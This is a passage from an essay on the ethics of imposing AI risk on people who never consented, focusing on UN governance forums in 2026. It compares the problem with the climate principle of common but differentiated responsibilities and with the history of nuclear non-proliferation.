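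Perhaps people would consent to the risk if asked. A surgeon may presume an unconscious patient's consent, but only because he can't ask her and waiting would endanger her. Developers could ask at least some of the people they endanger. The answers would differ, since people who expect to gain more can rationally accept more risk, as in the earlier example of the developer and the outsider.

The demand for consent is too strong if taken literally, though. Among eight billion people somebody will always refuse, and if each person had a veto, no country could build a dam. For risks that fall on a whole population, representation has to replace individual consent. Altman seems to accept this. According to Hürriyet Daily News, he told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments should help shape them.

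Elections make a government accountable only to its own voters. If a government builds a nuclear power station five kilometres from its border after a fair vote, the vote gives it some authority to accept the risk for its own citizens, but none to accept it for the village on the other side. Similarly, American voters can punish a president who lets OpenAI take too much risk, but Congolese voters can't, and Chinese citizens can't vote out their own leaders either. Even if every US citizen approved of a training run, about 96% of the people at risk would have had no vote.

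Compensation can't solve this problem in the worst case. Endörfer compares paying $500,000 to each person injured by debris from a flight with paying fifty cents in advance to everyone under the flight path. If the chance of injury is one in a million, both schemes are worth fifty cents per person on average, so a risk-neutral person has no reason beforehand to prefer either. Yet it would be callous to tell someone who has lost an arm that he has already had his fifty cents. Defenders of the ex ante view can reply that we also have a duty to help the injured. Endörfer answers that if this help is worth about as much as full compensation, the ex post view would also permit flying and so is no longer too strict, and that if it is only a lift to the hospital, it is still callous.

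Nobody is left to pay or receive compensation after an extinction, so people could only be compensated in advance, for bearing the risk. A developer could offer cash or free access to its models, but it would have to offer it to everyone. Madeleine Hayenhjelm, a philosopher who works on risk, proposes in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to risk a reparable kind of harm on a scale that nobody could realistically repair. This rule suits AI well, because a company that could rebuild one hospital's computer system might not be able to rebuild a continent's. But it must not become a ban on every risk of irreparable harm, since any car journey can kill somebody.

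### Who had a say in 2026

The United Nations has gone furthest in offering representation to people outside the two leading AI countries. It chose the 40 members of its Scientific Panel from more than 2,600 candidates after an open call, and they come from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Members serve in a personal capacity and don't take instructions from any government or company, which helps their credibility as experts but means that they don't represent anyone. A Kenyan scientist on such a panel can make sure that it looks at evidence from Kenya, but she can't accept or refuse a risk on behalf of Kenyans.

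Governments can at least claim to do that, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance was open to all of them. The UN's announcement, carried by IT-Online, promised every government an equal seat and acknowledged that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences had so far had the least say. According to the event's official page, the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July, so about 30 member states sent nobody. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations.

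Other counts of attendance differ. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 from more than 170. Some may have counted registrations and others the people who attended. Attendance was broad by any of these counts. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who talked mostly about adoption and economic growth.

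More than 1,500 organisations and individuals had sent written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. Civil society in the Global South also prioritised safety, so the governments' ranking does not necessarily mean that poor countries care less about catastrophe than activists do. Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for agreed "red lines" around unacceptable uses of AI.

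The two priorities also overlap. Consent has to be informed, and a government without anyone who can test a model can't make an informed decision to accept or refuse its risks. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) for help in building the ability to evaluate AI systems and for a real part in setting safety standards. It regards discussions of AI governance as legitimate only if the Global South has an equal voice in them. But many of its requests, such as national control of training data and compulsory technology transfer, have little to do with safety.

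CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, also asked for industry to take part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance "on equal footing with governments". Industry has knowledge that the Dialogue needs, but a developer with equal standing would help to decide whether other people must accept the risks it creates. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argued for including the public, saying that people across the world want a part in these debates. Public participation would help those whose governments represent them badly.

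The Dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs rather than an agreement. The co-chairs recorded calls to give countries not only access to AI but also the ability to develop, shape and govern it. In more than 500 submissions, contributors had asked for the process to continue, and the Dialogue will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarise a meeting of policy specialists who disagreed about the Dialogue's worth. More than one saw it as the Global South's first genuine opportunity to influence AI governance, while others found its discussions abstract. They also noted that the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more.

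The Security Council has more power and far fewer seats. Four speakers were invited to its September meeting, and three of them ran AI companies. These were Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in. The fourth was Bengio. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Pakistan could take part as members because they held two-year elected seats, which carry no veto. Pakistan's seat expires at the end of 2026.

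### What developing countries asked for

At that meeting, Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, objected both to developing countries being "mere users" of technology and to their being "mere recipients of standards and norms", according to The Straits Times. Better access to chatbots would answer only the first objection, because the second is a demand for representation.

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects similar demands that other leaders made in the General Assembly that week. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a technology affecting every state "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa wanted an African stake in making the rules and, like the Congolese prime minister, brought up the minerals the industry needs. Türkiye called for a UN convention. Bangladesh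 asked for technology transfer and affordable access, and India defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

None of the governments in the collection asked developers to stop. Nigeria's vice-president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI in advance. If these governments speak for their citizens, the Global South does not uniformly want protection from Silicon Valley. But wanting AI for farms and hospitals is not the same as accepting a chance of extinction, and nobody asked them whether they accept it. Even if Argentina did, it couldn't accept that chance on behalf of Barbados.

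Pakistan came closest to addressing the risk itself. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Council that his government took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but warned that "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control access to the technology.

Whether he is right depends on the form of pacing. If governments forbid training any model more powerful than today's best, the leading companies keep the models they have, and a Pakistani company must stay within a limit it had no part in setting. If only the leading developers have to pause for safety tests, others get a chance to catch up. Export controls on chips are the clearest case of gatekeeping, because they restrict who can build AI and leave the leaders free to continue. Giving Pakistan a say in the design of any slowdown would be the best protection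 against gatekeeping, and would also make Pakistan more likely to comply.

### Is there time to ask?

One objection is that 193 governments can't decide anything quickly. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, points out that many of the UN's procedures date from the era of telegrams. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue in August 2025, the first session took place more than ten months later, and the next, in New York, is another ten months after that. The New York session falls within the 6 to 12 months that Amodei gave in his warning about a swarm of agents taking over the internet.

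Wide participation can weaken a decision as well as delay it. If every state has to agree, the least willing one sets the terms, and states as different as Nigeria and Finland would have trouble agreeing on which fears about AI are excessive.

Urgency is mostly an argument for stopping quickly. Someone playing Russian roulette with another person's life needs that person's permission to pull the trigger but not to put the gun down. A developer that sees a dangerous result can likewise halt a training run immediately without consulting other countries. The halt may disappoint customers and delay a useful drug, so other people have some claim to a hearing. But the hearing can come afterwards, just as an inspector who finds a leaking chlorine tank closes the plant before hearing objections.

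The case for deciding without wide consultation is stronger when waiting to go ahead would be dangerous. If a new model has found a flaw in software that most banks use, its developer may need to give the model to the people who can repair the flaw before attackers find it. Asking every government first would take months and probably leak the secret. In such a case a small group should decide, but its permission could lapse after, say, 90 days unless a wider body renews it. Each region could choose a few members to represent it on that body, so that all 193 states needn't take part, provided that the members can see the evidence and the developer doesn't decide what counts as an emergency.

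## Climate change: common but differentiated responsibilities

Governments have spent more than thirty years trying to divide the work of preventing climate change, starting with a dispute over how to count emissions. Their main tool is the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), under which all states share a duty to protect the climate, but each state's obligations depend on its contribution to the problem and its capacity to act. No other attempt to assign unequal duties for a shared danger has been tested for as long.

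### Whose emissions count

In 1990 the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research group in Washington, published estimates of each country's greenhouse gas emissions. It attributed almost half of the total to developing countries and ranked Brazil third, behind the United States and the Soviet Union. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, the Indian environmentalists Agarwal and Narain (1991) called the idea that India and China shared the blame "environmental colonialism".

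Some of their objections were about data. WRI had used Brazil's loss of 8 million hectares of Amazon forest in 1987 as the average for the whole decade. But 1987 was the last year in which landowners could get a tax credit for clearing forest, so many rushed to clear it. A survey covering ten years put the average loss at 1.7 million hectares a year, and WRI's own revised figure was 2.3 million. Agarwal and Narain calculated that using a ten-year average would cut Brazil's share of the world's net carbon dioxide emissions from nearly 15% to 5.6%.

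Their more important objection concerned the oceans and forests that absorb part of what people emit. Suppose a rich country and a poor one together emit 1,000 units of carbon dioxide a year, and nature absorbs 500. The other 500 stay in the air and warm the planet. How we divide the absorbed 500 between the two countries determines how much of the excess each is responsible for.

| | Rich country | Poor country |
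|---|---|---|
| People | 200 million | 800 million |
| Emissions | 700 | 300 |
| Excess, if we divide the 500 in proportion to emissions | 350 | 150 |
| Excess, if we divide the 500 equally per person | 600 | None, with 100 to spare |

The poor country is responsible for 30% of the excess under the first method and none under the second, for the same emissions. The second method let Agarwal and Narain claim that India and China were not responsible for even one kilogram of the carbon dioxide building up in the atmosphere. They also proposed tradeable permits, which would let the poor country in the example sell its spare 100 units to the rich one.

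Equal shares per person are a natural starting point for dividing something that nobody made and everybody needs. But they don't account for past emissions, and counting those would make the rich country's position worse. They also give a country a larger share if its population grows.

They also treat all emissions as equally important. In *Back to Basics*, Agarwal argues that a tonne of gas from a New Yorker is not equal to a tonne from a peasant in Chad, because the first comes from luxury and the second from survival. He says luxury emissions should fall to make room for survival emissions. Henry Shue brought the same distinction into philosophy in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993). He also asked how wealth would have to be distributed for bargaining over such questions to be fair.

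The distinction is persuasive but hard to write into a treaty. Electricity from an Indian power station may run a hospital ward or cool a shopping mall, and an inspector measuring emissions at the plant can't tell which. Negotiators ended up classifying countries rather than emissions, so a millionaire in Mumbai is grouped with the poor and a cleaner in Detroit with the rich.

WRI's president, Gus Speth, had already conceded that industrial countries were largely responsible and had the most resources, but he worried about future emissions. Global emissions would rise by 28% if China and India reached the world average per person, and by 68% if they reached France's level. Speth thought developing countries were right to expect others to act first, but that pressing the point too far could lead to "a tragic stalemate".

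Agarwal and Narain wrote that "all of us will suffer" from warming, but that the overconsumption of a few had caused it. They thought WRI had used "one worldism" to present the blame as shared too.

### The wording of 1992

States adopted CBDR at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Principle 7 of the non-binding Rio Declaration bases states' "common but differentiated responsibilities" on their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". In the same principle, developed countries acknowledge a responsibility of their own, citing both their contribution ("the pressures their societies place on the global environment") and their capacity ("the technologies and financial resources they command").

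The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, negotiated at the same time, is a binding treaty. Under Article 3(1), the parties should protect the climate "on the basis of equity" and in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Developed countries should therefore "take the lead". The article mentions capacity but not contribution.

Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, explains that negotiators made this omission because they were more careful with a text that would bind them. The convention's preamble notes that most past and current emissions came from developed countries, but its drafters deliberately did not connect this fact to responsibility. The United States also proposed several amendments to keep CBDR from becoming a general rule of law outside the convention.

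Rich countries were willing to help on the ground that they could, like the city hospital in the chlorine tank case. If they accepted that they owed help because they had contributed to climate change, they would be in the chemical company's position, and poor countries could demand compensation.

States could leave the question open in 1992 because both grounds applied to much the same countries. According to figures Rajamani cites from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, developed countries produced 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019. The developing regions produced 28%, and the least developed countries 0.4%.

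### Kyoto's fixed lists

The convention used lists of countries to assign different duties. All parties had to report their emissions and adopt climate programmes. The industrial countries in Annex I, which included the former communist states of Europe, also had to adopt policies to limit emissions. A richer group within it, Annex II, had to help developing countries with the cost. Countries did not have to meet a test of income or emissions to be listed. Rajamani notes that they placed themselves on the lists, and that Annex I roughly matched the membership of the OECD, a group of rich economies. Every country outside Annex I counted as developing.

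The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for 37 states and the European Union, which had to cut their emissions to an average of 5% below the 1990 level over 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no targets.

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that set new emission limits for developed countries unless it also set limits for developing countries in the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

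The senators had a reasonable point that a treaty could not stop global emissions from rising if it set no limits for the fastest-growing economies. China's emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012. The senators' position was much weaker as a claim about fairness, because when they voted, the average American emitted roughly seven times as much carbon dioxide as the average Chinese person.

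The countries that stayed bound by their Kyoto targets met them collectively, partly because heavy industry in the former communist states had collapsed after 1990. Some states then agreed to a second round of targets for 2013 to 2020. Governments were so slow to ratify this round that it entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the day it ended, and no third round followed.

### Self-set pledges under Paris

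By the time of the Paris conference in 2015, the lists no longer reflected which countries emitted the most. China now emits about 30% of the world's greenhouse gases each year, the United States about 11% and India about 8%. Per person, Americans still emit around one and a half times as much as Chinese people and six times as much as Indians. Developed countries wanted to abandon the lists, while developing countries, especially the big emitters, wanted to keep the protection the lists gave them.

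Rajamani traces how negotiators got around this. The 2011 decision that launched the talks left out CBDR. The principle returned in 2014, after a joint statement by the United States and China, with the words "in the light of different national circumstances" added. China and India could argue that these words changed nothing, because capabilities had always evolved. The United States could argue that a country's duties would now grow with its economy. The Paris Agreement adopted the phrase and dropped the lists. It still referred to "developed" and "developing" countries, but did not define either term.

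Every party to the Paris Agreement must submit a climate pledge every five years, and each chooses what to pledge. A new pledge is supposed to go further than the last one and to reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". Developed countries "should" continue to take the lead with absolute targets for their whole economies, and the agreement encourages other countries to move towards such targets over time. The last draft used "shall", but American negotiators insisted on "should" in the final hours because a new binding target would have needed the Senate's consent.

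Each country also has to explain why its pledge is "fair and ambitious". Rajamani points out that countries pick the measures of fairness themselves and that their choices are largely self-serving. This is a problem even if nobody lies. Suppose three countries together need to cut emissions by 100 units, and there are two respectable ways to divide the cuts.

| Country | Share by past emissions | Share by current emissions | The share it prefers |
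|---|---|---|---|
| Old industrial | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| New industrial | 30 | 55 | 30 |
| Poor | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 70 |

Either measure would allocate the full amount if every country used it. When each country uses the measure that gives it the smaller share, 30 units are left over, and all three can defend their pledges as fair. The agreement has no procedure for allocating the remainder. Every five years, governments review only their collective progress, so the review can't conclude that a particular country has done too little. The first review, in 2023, found that the world was not on track. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting global emissions by 43% from their 2019 level by 2030, and by 60% by 2035.

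### Sums promised and sums paid

The Paris Agreement kept the old division between countries for finance. Under Article 9, developed countries "shall provide financial resources" to developing ones for cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate. This duty is binding, but the agreement doesn't specify an amount.

The amounts come from political promises. In Copenhagen in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020. By the OECD's count, they reached $83.3 billion in 2020 and first passed the target in 2022, with $115.9 billion. Most of the public money was loans. Oxfam, which counts only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift, put the real value for 2022 at no more than $35 billion. Oxfam's figure is the better guide to what rich countries gave up, because a borrower that repays a loan with interest has mostly paid for its own protection.

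At the 2024 conference in Baku, governments set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion. The European Union and the United States wanted China and the rich Gulf states to become donors, but the final text only encourages developing countries to contribute voluntarily.

"Loss and damage" refers to harm that people can no longer prevent or adapt to, such as the loss of an island to the sea. Of all climate payments, those for loss and damage come closest to compensation, and rich countries resisted them the longest. The Paris Agreement has an article on loss and damage, but the accompanying decision rules it out as a basis for liability or compensation. Governments agreed to create a fund in 2022 and opened it a year later. By 2025 they had pledged less than $1 billion in total and had not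 paid all of it. All contributions are voluntary, so legally they are gifts from those who can afford them.

### The International Court of Justice in July 2025

A group of law students from the Pacific islands started a campaign to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. Vanuatu took up their cause, and in 2023 the General Assembly asked the Court what states owe one another on the issue. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. Their opinion is advisory and not itself binding, but it interprets binding law.

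The judges began by calling climate change "a quintessentially universal risk to all States" to which all states contribute, though to very different degrees. They then read CBDR as a way to distribute burdens fairly, taking into account "historical and current contributions" to emissions as well as present capabilities and national circumstances. This reading restored contribution to the principle, after the drafters of 1992 had carefully left it out.

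The Court also replaced the division between developed and developing states with a "spectrum". The most developed states, which have emitted a great deal and have the means to cut emissions, are at one end. The least developed, which have caused little harm and had little economic growth, are at the other. States that have developed considerably since 1992 are in between, and some of them now emit a lot and can afford to act. A state's status as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances.

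The underlying duty is due diligence. A state must take all reasonable measures to prevent serious harm from activities under its control, but does not have to guarantee success. The judges called the standard for climate change "stringent" and made it depend on a state's means, so a rich state with strong institutions has to do more than a poor one. A state that lacks the resources to obtain or use the science may not be at fault for failing to act on it. But limited means do not excuse a state from the duty altogether, or justify undue delay.

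The judges held that each country's pledge under the Paris Agreement has to be the most it can do, and that all the pledges together have to be capable of keeping warming to 1.5°C. They rejected some governments' argument that each country could decide entirely for itself what to pledge. They also held that developed countries must provide enough finance for the agreement's goals to be achievable, although there is no fixed sum. Whether the amount is enough is judged partly by what developed countries can afford and what developing countries need.

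A state also has to control its companies. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, regards this as the unifying theme of the opinion. A government can be responsible if it fails to pass the laws needed to limit emissions by private firms, even if it emitted nothing itself. Foster also stresses that any state, even one that has not suffered special harm, may hold another to account for breaking these duties.

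### What legal scholars make of it

Rajamani, who advised Vanuatu in the case, thinks the Court settled the old dispute over historical responsibility, though she acknowledges that the treaties gave it little support. The only reference to "historical responsibility" in any decision made under the treaties is in the preamble to a 2010 text, which the judges did not cite. The Mexican hosts of that year's conference wrote the text themselves and presented it in the final hours as a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

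She finds the judges more timid on other points. When they explained what due diligence requires under customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, they discussed states' capabilities at length but did not explain how past emissions count. They also did not decide whether CBDR is a binding rule. In their view, it guides the interpretation of existing obligations but creates no new ones. And they did not make vulnerability a ground for treating states differently, although vulnerable states had brought the case.

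Several judges wrote separately. Abdulqawi Yusuf accused the Court of drawing a "formalistic veil" over the disparities between states' emissions. Xue Hanqin objected to the spectrum. She counted 40 developed states, 44 least developed ones and 110 in between, and argued that the middle group had no basis in the treaties and no clear criteria. Rajamani agrees that there are no criteria for the middle group, but replies that the treaties never had any for the other groups either. Dalveer Bhandari and Sarah Cleveland, by contrast, warned that CBDR is not a "get-out-of-jail card".

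The Court also left the "polluter pays" principle out of the law it applied, because the climate treaties don't contain it. In *Principles of International Environmental Law, including CBDR*, Foster explains that the judges associated the principle mainly with private firms and with strict liability, which means having to pay for harm even without fault. So past emissions can raise the standard a state must meet today, but they don't by themselves create a debt. This is weaker than Shue's version of the contribution principle, which would hold a country responsible for the advantage it gained.

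Nobody has the job of moving a country along the spectrum. Badanova (2025) shows that governments disagreed widely before the Court. Argentina wanted to keep the 1992 lists, South Africa thought that more countries might identify themselves as developed, and Japan argued that the categories change over time. She asks what would happen if a country on Annex I became poor. The Green Climate Fund, the main UN climate fund, supports only countries that are not on that list, and it is unclear who would decide that an Annex I country now qualifies.

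The opinion's practical effect will therefore depend on courts and on pressure from other governments. Rajamani reports that lawyers have already used it effectively in national cases, including one against the Netherlands. Within the UN process, each country still decides which group of countries it belongs to and what is fair.

### The United States outside the agreement

President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The country had already been out of the agreement once, from November 2020 to February 2021. In January 2026 Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention itself, which takes effect a year after formal notice. In 1997 the Senate had set conditions for accepting limits on American emissions. Trump went further and rejected both the danger and the duty to act on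 it, telling the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that climate change was a "con job".

The United States has the largest total of past emissions and has withdrawn most fully from the international climate effort. Foster points out that even after it leaves the treaties, customary law on preventing serious environmental harm still binds it. But an advisory opinion can't make a government comply, and other states would find it hard to enforce that law against a country with a veto in the Security Council.

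### Did humanity cause it?

Historians have a debate similar to the one between Speth and his Indian critics. Some scientists call the present age the Anthropocene because humans have become a force that shapes the planet. The name suggests that humanity as a whole caused the change.

In *The Climate of History* (2009), the historian Chakrabarty defends thinking about human beings as a species. Farming became possible about ten thousand years ago because the climate settled into a range in which grasses such as wheat and barley could grow. No economic system produced that stability, and every society since, capitalist or socialist, has depended on it. He concludes that a history of capitalism can explain much about how warming began, but not what warming puts at risk.

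He raises the objection that a "species" blamed for warming should not include the poor, who emit so little, when the fault lies with rich countries and with the rich in poor ones. He replies that nothing in human nature made warming inevitable, and that people "stumbled" into it through industry. He adds that thinking about the species is compatible with CBDR. In his view, warming is "a shared catastrophe that we have all fallen into", whether one blames the West for its past or China for its future. Later in the essay, he says that the rich have no lifeboats, citing drought in Australia and fires in wealthy parts of California.

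Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg rejected this in *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014). They argue that a small group of British factory owners chose steam power, and that most people alive at the time had no part in the decision. At the start of this century, they add, the poorest 45% of people produced 7% of emissions, while the richest 7% produced half. They think a species can't be the cause if most of its members did so little. They also think the rich will have lifeboats for as long as human societies exist, and cite the contrast between the black and white neighbourhoods of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. *Beyond the Intimations of Mortality* makes the related criticism that Chakrabarty's essay is apolitical and neglects exploitation.

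In *Climate and Capital*, Chakrabarty (2014) argues that warming brings together the histories of the Earth, of life and of industrial civilisation, which move at very different speeds. He imagines a world with the same population as ours, where everyone is equally prosperous and lives on cheap fossil fuel. That world would be fairer than ours but also hotter, because billions of people who are now poor would have emitted much more. Injustice therefore can't fully explain the climate crisis.

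The thought experiment refutes the view that equality alone would have prevented warming. It doesn't show that humanity caused the actual warming, because people who would have burned coal in the imagined world didn't burn it in this one. Malm and Hornborg are right about the cause. Whether some people would have lifeboats depends on how bad the disaster is, as in the example of the three viruses. "Humanity" can accurately describe those in danger even when only some people created the danger, and Principle 7 distinguishes these groups better than many of the historians did.

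### Wide participation, slow results

CBDR's main achievement is that nearly every country joined the UN climate treaty. India and Ethiopia would very likely not have signed a treaty in 1992 that asked them for the same cuts as Germany. After joining, they accepted duties that grew over time, from reporting in 1992 to regular pledges in 2015. The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century, which is dangerous but well below what many scientists feared before the Paris Agreement. Cheap solar panels probably account for much of the improvement, and nobody can tell how much the treaties contributed.

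A large part of the problem arose while governments were negotiating about it. According to IPCC figures cited by the International Court of Justice, 42% of all human-caused emissions from the start of industrialisation to 2019 came after 1990. Kyoto set targets for only some countries, and eighteen years passed before Paris brought pledges from all of them. Over that time Kyoto's targets covered a shrinking share of the world's emissions, which was more or less the stalemate Speth had predicted.

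Unequal duties were only one reason the United States rejected climate agreements. In 1997 the Senate objected that developing countries had no limits on their emissions. The Paris Agreement asked every country for a pledge and let the United States write its own, yet the United States has left twice. Its objection to differentiation may have been sincere, but meeting that objection was not enough to keep it in. Rich countries also weakened their case for asking more of China and India by providing climate finance late and mostly as loans.

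The design is more clearly to blame for the outdated lists. Singapore and Qatar are richer per person than most of the countries in Annex II, but they have never been on either list. According to Badanova, governments added Croatia, Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus and a few other European states to Annex I, and took Turkey off Annex II after a long political dispute. No large developing economy was ever added to either list.

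The convention let governments amend the lists but gave them no rule for doing so, and a country that would have to pay more after changing lists had a strong reason not to change. If governments had agreed in 1992 on a threshold, such as a level of income and emissions per person above which a country changed lists automatically, they would not have had to argue over each country separately. They would have argued over the threshold instead, but when few of them knew which side of it they would be on thirty years later.

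## Nuclear weapons: a common danger and two classes of state

The climate treaties place the heaviest demands on the countries that contributed most to the danger. The main nuclear treaty, by contrast, lets the first five countries to test the weapons keep them for now and forbids all others to have any. Yet its stated purpose is to protect all of humanity. Governments had been appealing to that purpose for more than twenty years when they signed the treaty.

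### The American offer of 1946

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the offer to a new UN commission. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he addressed the delegates as "My Fellow Citizens of the World" and told them to choose between "World Peace or World Destruction".

Most of the plan came from an American government report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had helped write. The report argued that inspectors alone could not stop a country from secretly making a bomb. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. If anyone else ran such a plant, that alone would prove a violation. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement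 collapsed.

Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it in the Security Council. The United States would dispose of its bombs only once the control system was working. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union would therefore reveal its secrets at the start, while the United States would give up little until later and could abandon the process halfway without losing much. The paper calls this a "hidden U.S. veto".

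Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would destroy all their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, and the veto would remain. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could reliably check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

Each government wanted the other to take the risk of going first, but a better order of steps would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, his foreign minister condemned the American offer as a way to preserve a monopoly, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that a Soviet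 diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted no outside interference. By mid-1946 the American administration had also lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes.

At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote had no effect because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

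Baruch was right about the danger of nuclear weapons, and he claimed to represent "the peoples of the world". But his plan would have left the United States as the only country with the bomb until the transition ended, with a large say in when that happened. A government could accept his warning of world destruction and still refuse those terms.

### "All, equally, are in peril"

By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs. That July the philosopher Bertrand Russell released *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), an appeal that he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. They wrote as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt". They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and tried to avoid any word that would appeal to one side in the Cold War more than the other.

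The Russell-Einstein Manifesto said that banning the bomb would not be enough, because both sides would start making bombs again as soon as a war broke out. It therefore urged all governments, with or without nuclear weapons, to renounce war itself. One signatory, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, added a note that all countries would have to agree to any limits on their sovereignty, presumably so that the strongest could not dictate them.

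"All, equally, are in peril" is accurate if the war kills everyone, but preparations for it were already harming some people more than others. The manifesto mentions Japanese fishermen injured by radioactive dust from an American test at Bikini in 1954. It doesn't mention the people of Rongelap, another atoll in the Marshall Islands, who were also in the path of the dust. The United States, which administered the Marshall Islands on behalf of the UN, exploded 67 nuclear devices there between 1946 and 1958.

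### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opens with the same appeal. Its preamble, as printed in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, refers to "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war" and says that the spread of nuclear weapons would make such a war more likely. These claims support stopping more countries from getting the weapons, but they don't justify letting the countries that already had them keep them. Those countries were supposed to keep their weapons only while they negotiated the abolition of nuclear weapons.

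The main articles divide rights and duties as follows.

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not hand over weapons or help others to get them | Must not make or accept weapons |
| III | Need not accept inspections | Must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material |
| IV | Must help to spread peaceful nuclear technology | Have a right to that technology |
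| VI | Must negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and disarm | Have the same duty, but no nuclear weapons to give up |
| VIII | Can each block any amendment | Can block one only while on the IAEA's board |
| IX | Exploded a device before 1 January 1967 | Did not |
| X | May withdraw on three months' notice | May do the same |

Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging canals, but nobody now wants such explosions. Article VII protects the right of regions to declare themselves free of nuclear weapons.

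The five are the United States, Russia (which took the Soviet Union's place), Britain, France and China. The treaty gave them this status because they had tested a bomb before a cutoff date, regardless of their conduct or need. The cutoff had the practical merit that no government could rush to test a bomb to qualify, since the date had passed more than a year before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

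Most governments accepted the division into two classes of state. According to the IAEA's bulletin for 1968, only Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against the treaty in the General Assembly. The 21 states that abstained included India, Brazil and France, even though the treaty would allow France to keep its nuclear weapons. India objected to the inequality, never joined the treaty and tested its first nuclear device in 1974.

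The duties also differ in how easy they are to verify. A non-nuclear state must forgo nuclear weapons from the day it joins, and inspectors can detect violations. Article VI sets no deadline, requires no specific number of reductions and provides for no inspections, so a nuclear-weapon state can claim for fifty years that it is still negotiating in good faith.

### What the two sides delivered

Nearly all the non-nuclear states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes that they later lost or gave up. India, Pakistan and Israel, which also have nuclear weapons today, never joined.

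In their first sixteen years under Article VI, the nuclear powers nearly doubled the world's stock of warheads, from about 38,000 when the treaty entered into force in 1970 to about 70,000 in 1986. Most of the reduction since then came from American and Russian agreements at the end of the Cold War, and it is hard to say how much the treaty contributed.

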